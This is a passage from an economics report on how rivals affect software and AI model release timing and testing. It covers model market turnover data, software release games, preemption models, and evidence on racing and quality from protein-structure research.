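Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, add data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, though some of them work at Microsoft. They too found frequent turnover among the leading models. More firms were using several models than before, but most still concentrated their use on one. The researchers take this as a sign that firms are trying out models rather than relying on several for long. If so, a developer that is no longer a customer's main supplier may lose most of that customer's spending, at least until the customer switches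 again.

Customers do not choose models on price and capability alone. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, yet Demirer and colleagues, quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, put open models' share of use below 30 per cent. Tunguz (2025), a venture investor citing OpenRouter's figures, gives a usual share of 22 to 25 per cent, with a brief rise to 35 per cent. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed people's comparisons of answers from randomly chosen models and found that tastes in style and formatting differ considerably. Some customers may therefore wait for a developer whose models suit them, even when a rival's model scores higher.

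Early popularity has not always lasted, however. According to Tunguz, the Chinese developer DeepSeek accounted for nearly 80 per cent of open-model use on OpenRouter in early 2025, but its share later dropped.

Open models also put a rough limit on how long a closed model stays distinctive. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. At that average lag, a developer that held back a leading model for four months would release it when a comparable open model was already available.

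The loss from a shorter delay depends mostly on whether customers stay after the developer's lead ends. Suppose that each week in the lead brings in new customers who are together worth 1 unit per week, and that a rival's next release will end the lead on a fixed date. An on-time release would lead for seven weeks, and one two weeks late would lead for five. If all the new customers leave when the lead ends, the developer loses 12 units by releasing late. If they all stay for another 50 weeks, it loses 112, and if a tenth of them stay that long, it loses 22 (own calculations).

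The turnover on OpenRouter and Azure points toward the lower end of that range for developers who buy access to models. It is weaker evidence about people who use chat applications. A company could narrow the range by tracking customers who left when a rival released a better model and counting how many returned once the company had caught up.

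## Setting a date against one rival: the software release games

The estimates so far treat a rival's release date as fixed, but the rival can also hurry or wait. Zeephongsekul and Chiera (1995), in *Optimal software release policy based on a two-person game of timing*, added this to the software release problem with a release game, in which two sellers each choose a release time and each one's profit depends on both choices. In their solution, each seller picks a date at random from a range. Other researchers spent the next 25 years working out when a solution of this kind holds.

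### Two sellers and one sale

Both sellers are developing programs that do the same job and become obsolete at the same time, T. The success probability, A(t), is the chance that a program released at time t wins the market. It rises from zero at the start, when the program is too faulty to sell, to a single peak, then falls back to zero at T. Ito, Dohi and colleagues point out in *The Software Release Games Revised* (1999) that in older games of timing, the chance of success only rises.

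Let p be what a seller receives if it wins, and C(t) the cost of testing and repairs from the basic model. A seller that releases first, at time t, expects a profit of

p·A(t) − C(t)

If the rival has already released, at time s, the seller expects

p·A(t)·[1 − A_rival(s)] − C(t)

The term in brackets is the probability that the rival's product failed. If the rival succeeded, the second seller sells nothing but still has to pay its costs. Ito and colleagues call p a unit price, but C(t) is the cost of the whole project, so p makes more sense as the value of winning the market.

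Suppose that two sellers each have the example program, and that winning is worth 10,000. This is the first numerical case in *Nash Equilibrium Strategies Revisited in Software Release Games*, by Saito and Dohi. The total cost for each seller is

C(t) = t + 170 + 850·e^(−0.06t)

The 170 is the cost of repairing all 34 faults at 5 each. The last term adds the extra 25 for each fault that testing has not yet found. For the success probability, the formula

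A(t) = 0.055·t^0.4·(1 − 0.0005t)

reproduces the paper's release dates and profit to within 1 per cent. It peaks at about 0.50 at time 571. The figures below are this report's own calculations from these two formulas, except where the text credits the paper.

A seller with no rival should wait until one more unit of testing adds only as much expected revenue as it costs, so that p·A′(t) = C′(t). This happens at about time 468, where A is 0.493. The expected revenue is 4,928, the cost is 638 and the profit is 4,290. The least-cost date of 65.5 is much earlier because the cost formula doesn't include the benefit of a better chance of making the sale.

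### Why a fixed date fails

Suppose both sellers plan to release at 468. If one moves its date slightly earlier, it will be first and can expect almost 4,290. The other then faces a 49 per cent chance that the market has gone, and can expect only about 1,860. It would do better to move its own date earlier too, so each seller has a reason to release before the other.

The undercutting stops at about time 80. If the rival will release then, a seller can earn about 2,790 by releasing just before it, and about the same by waiting until 430 in the hope that the rival fails. If the rival will release any earlier, waiting earns more. But if one seller waits until 430, the other does best to release just before 430 instead of at 80, and the undercutting starts again.

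No pair of fixed dates is therefore a Nash equilibrium. As in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium has to be in mixed strategies.

### How the random dates work

A seller will choose at random between two dates only if it expects the same profit from both, since otherwise it would drop the worse one. This condition is enough to work out the distribution of release dates.

Take two identical sellers. Let f(s) be the density of the rival's release time, so that f(s) times a short interval is the chance of a release in that interval. Let a be the earliest date either seller would choose. The chance that the rival has not won by time t is

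S(t) = 1 − ∫ₐᵗ A(s)·f(s) ds

A seller that releases at t therefore expects p·A(t)·S(t) − C(t). This must equal the same amount, V, at every date in the range. At the earliest date the rival cannot have won yet, so S(a) = 1 and

V = p·A(a) − C(a)

At later dates, the condition gives

S(t) = [V + C(t)]/[p·A(t)]

By its definition, S falls at the rate A(t)·f(t). Differentiating the last formula and dividing by −A(t) gives the density:

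f(t) = {[V + C(t)]·A′(t) − C′(t)·A(t)}/[p·A(t)³]

The range of dates ends where f reaches zero. After that date, another unit of testing costs more than it adds to expected revenue, even if the rival never releases later. The earliest date is set so that the total probability equals 1.

The paper's release dates run from about 65.7 to 421.5, and each seller expects a profit of 2,585. The table shows what a seller faces at several dates in that range.

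| Release time | Own chance of success if the rival has not won | Chance the rival has released | Chance the rival has won | Own faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65.7 | 0.28 | 0% | 0% | 0.66 |
| 80 | 0.30 | 23% | 7% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 44% | 13% | 0.08 |
| 150 | 0.38 | 71% | 23% | 0.004 |
| 200 | 0.41 | 85% | 28% | 0.0002 |
| 421.5 | 0.49 | 100% | 35% | almost 0 |

Waiting from time 100 to time 200 raises a seller's own chance of success from 0.33 to 0.41, but it costs another 98 and gives the rival a further 15 per cent chance of winning first. These effects cancel exactly, as they do between any two dates in the range. Half of all releases come before about time 108, long before a seller with no rival would release.

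The distribution can also describe what a seller believes about a rival whose plans it cannot see. This reading is probably more realistic, because few managers would choose a release date at random.

Each seller expects about 40 per cent less profit than it would with no rival, a loss of about 1,700. If the two sellers agreed on dates to maximise their combined profit, both would release at about 391 and expect about 3,100 each. Competing over the date accounts for about 500 of each seller's loss, and the rest comes from having a rival at all.

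Competition also does not produce a badly tested program here. Even the earliest release, at 65.7, comes just after the least-cost date, so customers receive no more faults than they would from a seller who only minimised costs, and usually far fewer.

If the value of winning, p, is 5,000 instead of 10,000, the dates start at about 55.5, and a little over a fifth of releases come before the least-cost date. The earliest release leaves about 1.2 faults in the program instead of 0.66. It comes sooner when the prize is smaller because a better chance of winning justifies less extra testing.

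### Three attempts at a solution

The calculation above is fairly simple because the sellers are identical. If their costs or success probabilities differ, each seller has its own condition to satisfy, and the published solutions had problems.

Zeephongsekul and Chiera gave each seller its own range of dates. Ruggeri and Soyer (2017), in *Game and Decision Models for Software Testing*, report that the solution covered only a particular case and was very hard to compute. Ito and colleagues describe a procedure of repeated guesses that does not always lead to a single answer and fails altogether for some values.

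Suppose one seller's range of release dates starts at 60 and its rival's starts at 70. The first seller can wait until 70 without any risk that its rival will release first, and its chance of success rises in the meantime. If that increase is worth more than the extra testing costs, the first seller should never release at 60, so the proposed strategies are not an equilibrium. Identical sellers avoid this problem because their ranges start at the same date.

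Ito and colleagues gave both sellers the same first and last dates. One seller's density may then add up to less than 1, and the formula puts the remaining probability on the last date. In the journal article *Software Release Games*, Dohi, Teraoka and Osaki (2000) presented a revised solution that they said overcame a "fatal problem" in the 1995 paper.

The revision in the 1999 paper also has a problem, because it continues the density up to the peak of A(t), where A′(t) is zero and the formula reduces to −C′(t)/[p·A(t)²]. This is negative whenever further testing adds to the total cost, and a probability density cannot be negative. In the example, the formula gives negative values from about 421.5 until the peak at 571, so the range has to end before the peak.

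Dohi later returned to the problem with Saito in *Nash Equilibrium Strategies Revisited in Software Release Games* (online 2020, journal issue 2022). The paper gives counterexamples to both the 1995 and the 2000 solutions, then proves that equilibria exist under stated conditions on the sellers' costs and success probabilities. Numerical results from the two earlier papers are therefore unreliable unless someone has checked that they meet those conditions.

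The 2020 paper has a problem too, in its second numerical example. That example uses

A(t) = 0.0055t·(1 − 0.0005t)

which exceeds 1 from about time 202 and reaches 2.75 at time 1,000. No probability can be greater than 1. The profits listed for the example also match release at a lone seller's best date instead of the equilibrium. Its comparison of average release times therefore says nothing reliable about competition. The first example has neither fault.

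### When a seller can see its rival

A game is noisy if a seller can see whether its rival has released, and silent if it cannot. The terms come from duels, where a silent gun lets a duellist fire without the opponent knowing. Zeephongsekul and Chiera called their game noisy, but Ito and colleagues point out that it is silent, since neither seller can respond to the other's release.

Being able to see the rival's release makes second place more valuable, so each seller has less reason to go first. In the silent game, a seller that plans to release at 100 does so even if its rival released at 80 and failed, because it can't see the failure. In the noisy game, it would see the failure and could wait until 468, as it would with no rival.

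In the noisy game of Ito and colleagues, the second seller expects a lone seller's best profit multiplied by the chance that the first has failed. Going first at time b and going second are equally good when

p·A(b) − C(b) = [1 − A(b)]·4,290

In the example, b is about 91, and both sides come to about 2,920. Before b, a seller would rather let its rival release first. The earliest release therefore moves from about 66 to about 91, and expected profit rises from 2,585 to about 2,920. The program released at 91 has about 0.14 faults left instead of 0.66.

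The formula slightly overstates the second seller's profit because it multiplies the whole profit, including costs, by the chance that the rival failed. A seller that loses therefore pays nothing for the testing it has already done. If it has to pay for that testing, b falls to about 86 and profit to about 2,870, but the earliest release is still well after 66.

Ito and colleagues also consider a second seller that waits for the highest chance of success instead of the highest profit. In the example, a seller with no rival left would then release at 571 instead of 468. That would reduce its profit by only about 1 per cent, because A(t) and the cost both change slowly by then.

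*Stochastic Marksmanship Contest Games with Random Termination* (Saito and Dohi, 2015) reports the same effect in a related game. Two players, each with one bullet, walk toward their own targets, and the first to hit wins. Their aim improves as they get closer, but the contest may end at any moment. As in the release game, waiting helps at first and then hurts. However, shooting costs nothing, so the game has no counterpart to the cost of testing.

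They calculated the silent and noisy games for players of different skill. In six cases, the earliest shot comes later in the noisy game, and both players' expected winnings are between 3 and 23 per cent higher (own calculation). The weaker player gains proportionally more in all six. A seventh case shows the same pattern, but some of its printed profits do not follow from the formulas.

Commercial releases are usually public, so the noisy game seems closer to most software markets. But the second seller in that game also has to find out at once whether the rival's product has failed, which may take months in practice. Until then, it is in much the same position as a seller in the silent game.

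### When one seller has the right to go first

Zeephongsekul extended the analysis in *Stackelberg strategy solution for optimal software release policies* (1996). In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a choice first, and the other, the follower, sees that choice and responds.

Saito and Dohi solve a leader-follower version of their shooting contest. The follower cannot shoot before the leader, so the leader can wait for its own best moment. In one case, the leader expects to win 0.148 units, up from 0.075 when neither player leads, while the follower's expected winnings barely change, from 0.224 to 0.222. Each player in their game is always better off as leader than as follower.

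The follower's small loss depends on how the rules treat ties. Here both players shoot at the same moment and each receives the prize as if the other were absent, though two sellers competing for one customer could not both make the sale.

If the follower loses ties in the software example, the leader releases at 468 and expects 4,290. The follower releases immediately afterwards and expects about 1,860. Together they expect 6,150, compared with 5,170 in the silent game, but the follower expects about 720 less than it would in that game. It would therefore accept the role only if something prevented it from releasing first, such as an exclusive contract held by the leader. Announcing a release date would not be enough, because the follower could release just before it. Sun (2025), in *To Commit or Not to Commit in Product-Innovation Timing Games*, likewise distinguishes markets by whether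 both firms, one firm or neither can commit to an entry date.

### What the games assume about the market

In these games, one seller's success leaves nothing for the other. Ruggeri and Soyer say this assumption might be acceptable for a single customer making a single purchase, such as a government department that needs one payroll system. With many customers, both sellers can succeed. A seller that loses half its customers by coming second has less reason to rush than one that loses them all.

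Prices are fixed too. Ruggeri and Soyer suggest that the later seller could lower its price, which would make p depend on the rival's success. The later seller could then win customers without releasing sooner, though it would earn less profit on each sale.

Each seller must also know both its own and its rival's probability of success. Ruggeri and Soyer consider this unrealistic in some cases and propose that each seller work from a range of guesses about its rival. These guesses would be hard to check, because a seller can see whether a rival's product succeeded on its release date but not how it would have done on another date.

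Each seller also has only one attempt. In the example, both products have about a 42 per cent chance of failing together, and the game then ends with the market unserved. Real sellers can repair a failed product and try again, so an early failure does less damage than in the model, though customers may hold it against the repaired version.

*Optimal Release Strategy for the Competing Software Vendors Based on Word-of-Mouth Effect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) models two vendors that can release in one of two periods. Usually the vendor that expects better word of mouth releases early and the other delays. But a vendor that expects very poor word of mouth also releases early if its rival expects very good word of mouth. An early release may therefore come from a vendor with a strong product or from one with a weak product and little hope of catching up.

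### Making success depend on faults

The most serious limitation is that A(t) depends on the release date but not on the faults in the program. Two programs released on the same day have the same chance of success under a given A(t), even if one started with twice as many faults. In the example, testing has removed almost all the faults by time 108, when about 0.05 are left, yet the success probability rises from 0.34 then to 0.49 at time 468. Something other than reliability must be improving, such as the product's features, but the seller's only costs in the model are for testing and repair.

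Suppose instead that the chance of success is proportional to the share of faults found:

A(t) = 0.5·(1 − e^(−0.06t))·(1 − 0.0005t)

The first bracket is N(t)/a from the basic model, and the second bracket allows for slow obsolescence. The factor of 0.5 keeps the highest chance of success close to its value in the first example. Costs and the value of winning stay the same. The table compares the two versions of the silent game.

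| | A(t) depends on the date only | A(t) depends on faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Best date for a lone seller | 468 | 76 |
| Lone seller's profit | 4,290 | 4,505 |
| Release dates in equilibrium | 65.7 to 421.5 | 17.1 to 75.1 |
| Half of releases come before | 108 | 23.5 |
| Faults left at that date | 0.05 | 8.3 |
| Profit of each seller in equilibrium | 2,585 | 2,693 |

Competition costs each seller about 40 per cent of a lone seller's profit in both versions, but its effect on customers differs greatly between them. In the second version, almost every release comes before the least-cost date of 65.5, and the earliest leaves about 12 of the 34 faults in the program. Testing raises the chance of success quickly at first, so the sellers compete over the period in which testers are still finding many faults.

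The second formula is an illustration, and real customers may care less about faults than it assumes. Still, comparing the two versions shows that a release game can predict either thorough testing or very little, depending on the shape of A(t). To apply a release game to an actual release, a seller would need to know how much an extra week of testing improves its chance of winning customers. In the release-game papers, that relationship is assumed rather than measured.

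## When a rival brings the release forward, and when it does not

In the release games, a seller facing a rival might test thoroughly or hardly at all, depending on the curve assumed for the chance of success. Economists have studied a wider group of timing games, about new technologies, patents and product versions. In these games, how early a seller releases depends mainly on how much more it earns by releasing first than second.

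### Undercutting until first place is worth no more than second

Preemption means acting earlier than one otherwise would to act before a rival. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) worked out how much earlier two competing firms act for this reason. Their argument about adoption also applies to release dates.

Suppose two sellers offer the example program, which has 34 faults. A product's quality is the share of its faults that testers have found by its release at time t, 1 − e^(−0.06t), and earnings per customer are proportional to quality. The market loses 1 per cent of its value per unit of time. The seller that releases first gets 60 per cent of the customers permanently, and the other gets 40 per cent. For simplicity, testing costs nothing. Earnings are expressed as a fraction of what a faultless product would earn from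 the whole market at time zero. All the figures are this report's own calculations.

A seller sure of releasing first would release at time 32.4, when the gain from another unit of testing no longer exceeds the loss from the shrinking market. It would earn 0.37, and a rival that released just afterwards would earn 0.25. The rival would therefore do better to release just before 32.4 and take the larger share, so each seller tries to release before the other, as in the silent game.

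Each time a seller moves its release earlier to undercut its rival, the first product's quality falls, so releasing first earns less. Releasing second still earns 0.25, because a seller whose rival has already released has no reason to hurry and can test until time 32.4. The undercutting stops at time 10.2, when releasing first also earns 0.25, because a seller that released any earlier would earn less than if it let its rival go first.

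The first product then reaches customers with 18 of its 34 faults. Both sellers earn the same, and the extra profit that first place once offered has gone. Economists call this rent equalization. (The earliest date in the noisy release game, about 91, came from the same condition.)

The date depends heavily on what the second seller keeps:

| Second seller's share of customers | First release | Quality at first release | Faults left | Each seller's earnings |
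|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.4 | 0.86 | 4.9 | 0.31 |
| 45% | 14.8 | 0.59 | 14.0 | 0.28 |
| 40% | 10.2 | 0.46 | 18.4 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 5.5 | 0.28 | 24.5 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 0.16 | 28.6 | 0.12 |

Even a lead of 55 to 45 cuts testing by more than half, because earnings change little near the best release date, just as the total cost does in the basic model.

Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms wait until the late date that suits them best together. That can't happen in the example, because even a moment's lead permanently raises a seller's share from 50 to 60 per cent. Waiting is more plausible if a short lead wins few lasting customers, as the research on pioneering brands suggests. Fudenberg and Tirole also show that the equal payoffs in the two-firm game do not extend to games with more firms.

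A rival that clearly cannot win may stop competing. In Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues' *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm with a tiny head start can sometimes preempt its rivals completely, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog it. A seller whose rivals have given up faces the same decision as a seller with no rivals, and can test for longer. The pressure to release early should therefore be greatest in close races.

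### A rival that may appear at any time

A seller often cannot see how far along a rival is. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) studies this situation in science, where researchers make breakthroughs in private and decide how long to develop an idea before disclosing it. Waiting improves the work, but another researcher may publish first and establish priority.

A simpler calculation shows the trade-off. It is an illustration and not their model. A seller's quality is again 1 − e^(−bt), and the market no longer shrinks, but a rival may appear at any moment, at a rate of h per unit of time. If the rival comes first, the seller gets nothing. Its expected earnings from releasing at time t are

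(1 − e^(−bt))·e^(−ht)

The second factor is the chance that no rival has appeared by then. Earnings are highest when

b·e^(−bt) = h·(1 − e^(−bt))

The left side is the quality that one more unit of testing would add. The right side is the quality the seller already has, multiplied by the chance of losing it all during that unit. Solving for quality gives

quality at release = b/(b + h)

and the release time is (1/b)·ln(1 + b/h). With b = 0.06, the results are:

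| h | Average wait for the rival | Quality at release | Release time | Faults left | Chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.86 | 32.4 | 4.9 | 72% |
| 0.03 | 33 | 0.67 | 18.3 | 11.3 | 58% |
| 0.06 | 17 | 0.50 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 50% |

If rivals appear as fast as testers find any given fault, the seller should release with half its faults still in the program.

The seller has less reason to hurry if second place is worth something. Suppose a beaten seller releases at once and keeps a share k of what its product would have earned. The best quality is then b/[b + (1 − k)h]. With h = 0.06, raising k from 0 to 0.5 raises the best quality from 0.50 to 0.67 and lengthens testing from 11.6 to 18.3 units.

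So far we have taken h as given, although the rival also chooses a release date. But the formula also holds in a simple race between two sellers. Suppose each seller gets its idea at random, at a rate of h, and then tests in secret until quality reaches b/(b + h). From the earliest date at which a release is possible, each seller faces a risk of h per unit of time that the other will release first, so neither can gain by testing for more or less time.

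Bobtcheff and colleagues use more general assumptions about how breakthroughs arrive and how ideas improve. They find a single equilibrium for two equally able researchers, and report that greater skill at discovering ideas and greater skill at developing them have contrasting effects on quality. In the illustration, if both sellers get ideas twice as fast (h rises from 0.03 to 0.06), quality falls from 0.67 to 0.50. If both instead test twice as fast (b rises from 0.06 to 0.12), quality rises from 0.67 to 0.80 and testing takes 13.4 units instead of 18.3.

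When researchers differ in ability, Bobtcheff and colleagues find that the faster discoverer also lets its ideas mature for longer. This is probably because having a slower rival makes waiting less risky. *To be The First or to be The Best* reaches a similar result with a model of two unequal firms whose progress is partly random. Each firm sets a quality target for release. The technologically stronger firm sets a higher target and ends up with a larger market share and more profit. Even so, both firms release earlier, and with lower quality, than either would as a monopolist. If this carries over to software, the least-tested product in a race will probably come from the weaker firm.

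### When the later product earns more

A firm has reason to preempt its rival only if releasing first is more profitable than releasing second. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) examined what happens when a firm can release a better product by waiting, in *Better Late than Early*. In their model, quality rises steadily until release, each firm releases once, and profits after both releases depend on the difference in quality. The second firm therefore chooses how much better to make its product than the first firm's.

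Each firm has a preferred release date, the one it would choose if it were sure of going first. Whether a rival brings the release forward depends on when going first starts to pay as well as going second. If that happens before the leader's preferred date, the firms undercut each other back to the date when the two pay equally, as in the example above. If it happens only later, neither firm undercuts. One releases a basic product at its preferred date and has the market to itself for a while, and the other continues development and earns more in the end. Dutta and colleagues call this a maturation equilibrium.

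The first firm would rather release second, but it cannot make its rival go first. If the rival waits, the first firm does best by releasing at its preferred date.

In Dutta and colleagues' worked example, customers differ in how much they will pay for quality. Selling to different kinds of customer softens price competition, so both firms gain from having unlike products. The firms wait only if customers are diverse enough. Under the paper's formulas, the least keen customer must value quality at less than about 3.4 per cent of what the keenest does, and the later firm then earns at most about 3.5 per cent more than the earlier one (own calculations).

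Even this result depends on the strange assumption that once two products are on sale, every customer must buy one of them, even customers who value the cheaper one at far less than its price. If customers can refuse both, the firms race even when the least keen customer places no value on quality (own calculation). The general argument still holds, but the example is weak evidence that maturation is common.

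In the example, the second firm releases 1/δ years after the first, where δ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later profits lose value. At 10 per cent, the gap is ten years. For software, δ would have to include the risk that the whole product becomes obsolete, which would shorten the gap.

Whether a rival brings the release forward can depend on development costs. In *Second‐Mover Advantages in Dynamic Quality Competition*, Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann‐Grube (2001) extended the model and found that if improving quality is cheap, the firms race to be first and earn the same. If it is expensive, they play a waiting game in which the second firm earns more, and its advantage grows with the cost. A plausible reason is that a firm with high running costs wants to stop development early, so its rival has no need to release even earlier. In *Innovation timing games*, Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube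 (2005) found a waiting game for new products when research costs are high, and for new production processes at any level of cost.

A late product may also be cheaper to make, because its seller can learn from the first. In *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022) modelled two firms that each hope to follow the other. The firms end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to enter first, and entry comes too late instead of too early. A long delay therefore does not prove that a seller is being careful, since the seller may be waiting to learn from a rival's mistakes.

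The maturation argument may not fit software well if its maker can patch it. Dutta and colleagues say their results still hold if a product improves somewhat after release, provided it improves faster in the laboratory than on the market. In Roy and Bagchi's model of patching, however, faults disappear faster after release. A seller gains little reliability by waiting if it could release now and remove the same faults sooner. Faster improvement in the laboratory is more likely for a redesign, or for any other change that would be hard to deliver as a patch.

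### Sellers with something to lose

Dutta and colleagues find that a seller with a product already on the market often cannot wait and let a newcomer release first. Waiting would seem natural, because the seller's new product takes some sales from its existing one.

Suppose the newcomer would want to release in March if it had to go first, and the established seller would want to release in June if it had to go first, because it has existing profits to protect. If March passes without a release, the established seller can conclude that the newcomer plans to go second with a better product, so its best response is to release first, in June. This holds only if the existing product earns a modest profit. Above a certain profit level, the established seller's preferred date is so late that the newcomer does better to go first.

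All this applies when waiting is worthwhile. Dutta and colleagues find that when the reward for releasing first is large enough to make firms race, firms with an existing product race too.

### How customers respond to quality

In the preemption example, the first seller kept its 60 per cent however bad its product was. Suppose instead that customers can judge quality before they buy, and that each seller's share of them is proportional to the quality of its product. Each seller chooses its release date without knowing the other's, and the market again shrinks by 1 per cent per unit of time.

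If customers also pay in proportion to quality, a better product wins more of them and earns more from each. Both sellers then test for about a fifth longer than a lone seller would, releasing at time 38.4 with a quality of 0.90 instead of at time 32.4 with a quality of 0.86.

But if every customer pays the same price for either product, both sellers release at 23.1 with a quality of 0.75 (own calculations). Better quality still attracts customers, but each seller's share rises more slowly as both products improve, and the seller earns no more from each customer. Longer testing therefore benefits a seller only if customers recognise a well-tested program and the seller can either charge more for it or win enough extra customers to make up for the delay.

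### Holding finished improvements back

Most software sellers release many versions, and they can finish an improvement without releasing it. Borkovsky (2017), in *The timing of version releases*, modelled two firms that build up a stock of improvements and choose when to put them into a new version. Each release has a cost, and each improvement may fail to make it into the product. The stock returns to zero after a release, whether or not the improvements made it in.

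Suppose the two firms' current products are equally good and each firm has four improvements in stock. If one firm releases and three of its improvements work, it leads by three but has none left in stock, while its rival still has four. Both firms can see all of this. The total number of customers is fixed, so a firm can gain customers only by taking them from its rival, which economists call business stealing.

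Borkovsky solved the model by computer for different strengths of brand preference, meaning how strongly customers favour one product for reasons other than quality and price. With weak preferences, a small lead in quality wins many customers. Firms that are close in quality invest heavily and release often until one dominates. With moderate preferences, the leading firm sometimes holds back its improvements and threatens to release them if its rival invests too much. The rival then invests less, and competition eases for a while. With strong preferences, a large lead provokes aggressive competition, so both firms avoid getting too far ahead and neither dominates.

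The truce and the fights over large leads occur only if firms can store improvements and choose when to release them. A seller may therefore be holding back a finished version as part of its strategy against a rival, even long after testing has ended.

A higher cost of release can also lead to more frequent releases. The higher cost makes it harder for a trailing firm to catch up, so the lead becomes more secure and both firms compete harder for it. A rule that made every release more expensive could have the same effect.

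These results come from calculations for particular values, not general proofs. Borkovsky also says that the model probably fits packaged consumer goods such as nappies best, since it doesn't allow for products that customers keep using for years. The model also leaves out faults that testing could find, so frequent releases in it are not necessarily poorly tested.

### Two software vendors and word of mouth

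Wang and colleagues modeled vendors that choose between an early and a delayed release, and compared competition with monopoly. They found that a vendor is more likely to release early when it has a competitor, and more likely still as competition gets stronger. This is the clearest support from a software model for the common belief that rivals push each other to release sooner.

A rival tends to bring the release forward, but in some conditions both vendors delay. If the difference between the word of mouth they expect is small, delay can leave them in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would earn more if both released early, but each does better by delaying whatever the other does. The usual worry about competition is the opposite, that it pushes sellers to release early when they would all prefer more testing.

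When both vendors expect moderately bad word of mouth, the one that expects worse may release early while the other delays. Wang and colleagues also find that the vendors' interests match society's only under some conditions, so their results give no general reason to prefer later releases.

### Growing markets

Wang and colleagues find that faster market growth makes delay more likely. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* reaches a similar conclusion about two firms deciding when to add capacity. If demand is very volatile or grows at close to the interest rate, both firms invest together at the date that is best for society. Otherwise, they invest at the wrong time.

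One reason to wait is that most customers are still to come, but this applies only when the market grows on its own, not when its growth starts at release. Growth can also shorten the gap between rivals. In a later version of Dai, Jiang and Wang's model (2023, *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*), the second firm enters immediately after the first only when demand is very high.

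A seller that wants to know which way a rival should move its own release date can start with four questions:

| Question | Release earlier if | Release later if |
|---|---|---|
| What does the second seller keep? | Little, and the first seller's customers stay | As much as the first seller, or more |
| Can buyers see quality? | No, or they pay the same for either product | Yes, and they pay more for the better product |
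| Can the sellers see each other? | No, and a rival could appear at any time | Yes, and each can respond before a lead is worth much |
| How does the market grow? | Growth starts when the product is released | It grows on its own, and a late seller can join at its current size |

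## Judging whether competition caused an undertested release

Most software has competitors, so almost any undertested release has a rival. To show that the rival caused the undertesting, one has to show that the seller would have tested for longer without it. One can't infer this from the number of faults in the product, because very different causes can produce the same number.

### Six causes, one result

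In the running example, a cost of delay of 4 brings the release forward from 65.5 to 38.7 and raises the number of faults left from 0.67 to 3.33. The table adds five other ways customers could end up with 3.33 faults (own calculations).

| Cause | Change in the example | Release time | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leave for a rival | Each unit of delay costs 4 | 38.7 | 3.33 |
| Testing is expensive | A unit of testing costs 5 instead of 1 | 38.7 | 3.33 |
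| Repair after release is cheap | A field fault costs 10 instead of 30 | 38.7 | 3.33 |
| Other people bear the harm | A field fault still costs 30, but the seller pays only 10 | 38.7 | 3.33 |
| Someone outside the project sets the date | A law or a minister requires a launch at 38.7 | 38.7 | 3.33 |
| Staff hide shortcuts | Staff skip 41 per cent of the tests and report them as done | 65.5 | 3.33 |

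Only the last cause is visible in these figures. The manager believes testing is complete, so the product ships on the normal date with five times the expected number of faults. To tell the other causes apart, an investigator needs schedules, test plans, budgets and internal messages.

### Four questions for a particular case

The best evidence that competition moved a release date is a pair of schedules, one from before the rival's announcement and one from after it. If the seller brought its date forward within days and recorded no other reason, the rival is the likely cause. Similar release dates alone don't show this, because two companies may both want to sell before the same holiday season. A seller that fears an unknown rival may also hurry from the start and never move its date. In that case, the evidence would be in the reasons managers gave when they first set the schedule.

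**Did the seller cut tests that it had planned?** A seller can bring its release date forward and still run every test by hiring more testers. If it never planned the test that would have found the fault, the cause may be poor judgement. It also matters when managers wrote the test plan, because if they had already set an early date, they may have left out tests that would not fit.

**Was the fault known, or could more testing have found it?** In the example, testers who continue from 38.7 to 65.5 have an 80 per cent chance of finding any particular remaining fault. If a fault is ten times harder to find than the rest, the chance is only 15 per cent (own calculations), so early release probably doesn't explain why a fault of that kind was missed. If the seller already knew about the fault, more testing wasn't needed to find it, and the investigator should ask why the seller released the product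 anyway.

**Would a seller without rivals have done the same?** This is the hardest question because nobody can observe the answer. The closest comparisons are the same company's products in markets where it has no competitor, or an organisation that does similar work without competing. Even a seller without rivals leaves some faults. In the example, it would have left 0.67 of the 3.33 faults, and competition accounts for the other 2.67.

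### Evidence from contested protein structures

The best measurement of how competition affects quality comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied teams that work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The archive also scores every structure on objective measures, such as how finely the experiment resolves the molecule and how well the proposed shape fits the data. Hill and Stein therefore had a measure of quality on the day of release, which is rare in research on competition.

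"Race to the Bottom: Competition and Quality in Science" builds on Bobtcheff and colleagues' model of researchers who develop ideas in secret, but also lets researchers choose which projects to enter. In the model, valuable projects attract more teams, so the most important work should also be the most rushed. To test this, Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each protein structure, using only facts known before anyone had solved it, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They then compared structures at the 90th and 10th percentiles of predicted citations, among 16,215 structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank by ordinary university and company laboratories.

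The high-value structures were over 60 per cent more likely to be in a race, though only about one in ten were. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The quality gap shrank somewhat but remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, so it is not only because careless scientists choose famous proteins.

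Valuable proteins might be harder to solve. Controlling for molecule size reduced the gap by only about 10 per cent, but size is not the only source of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore used a comparison group of 4,219 structures from publicly funded structural-genomics centres. These centres aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have much less reason to race.

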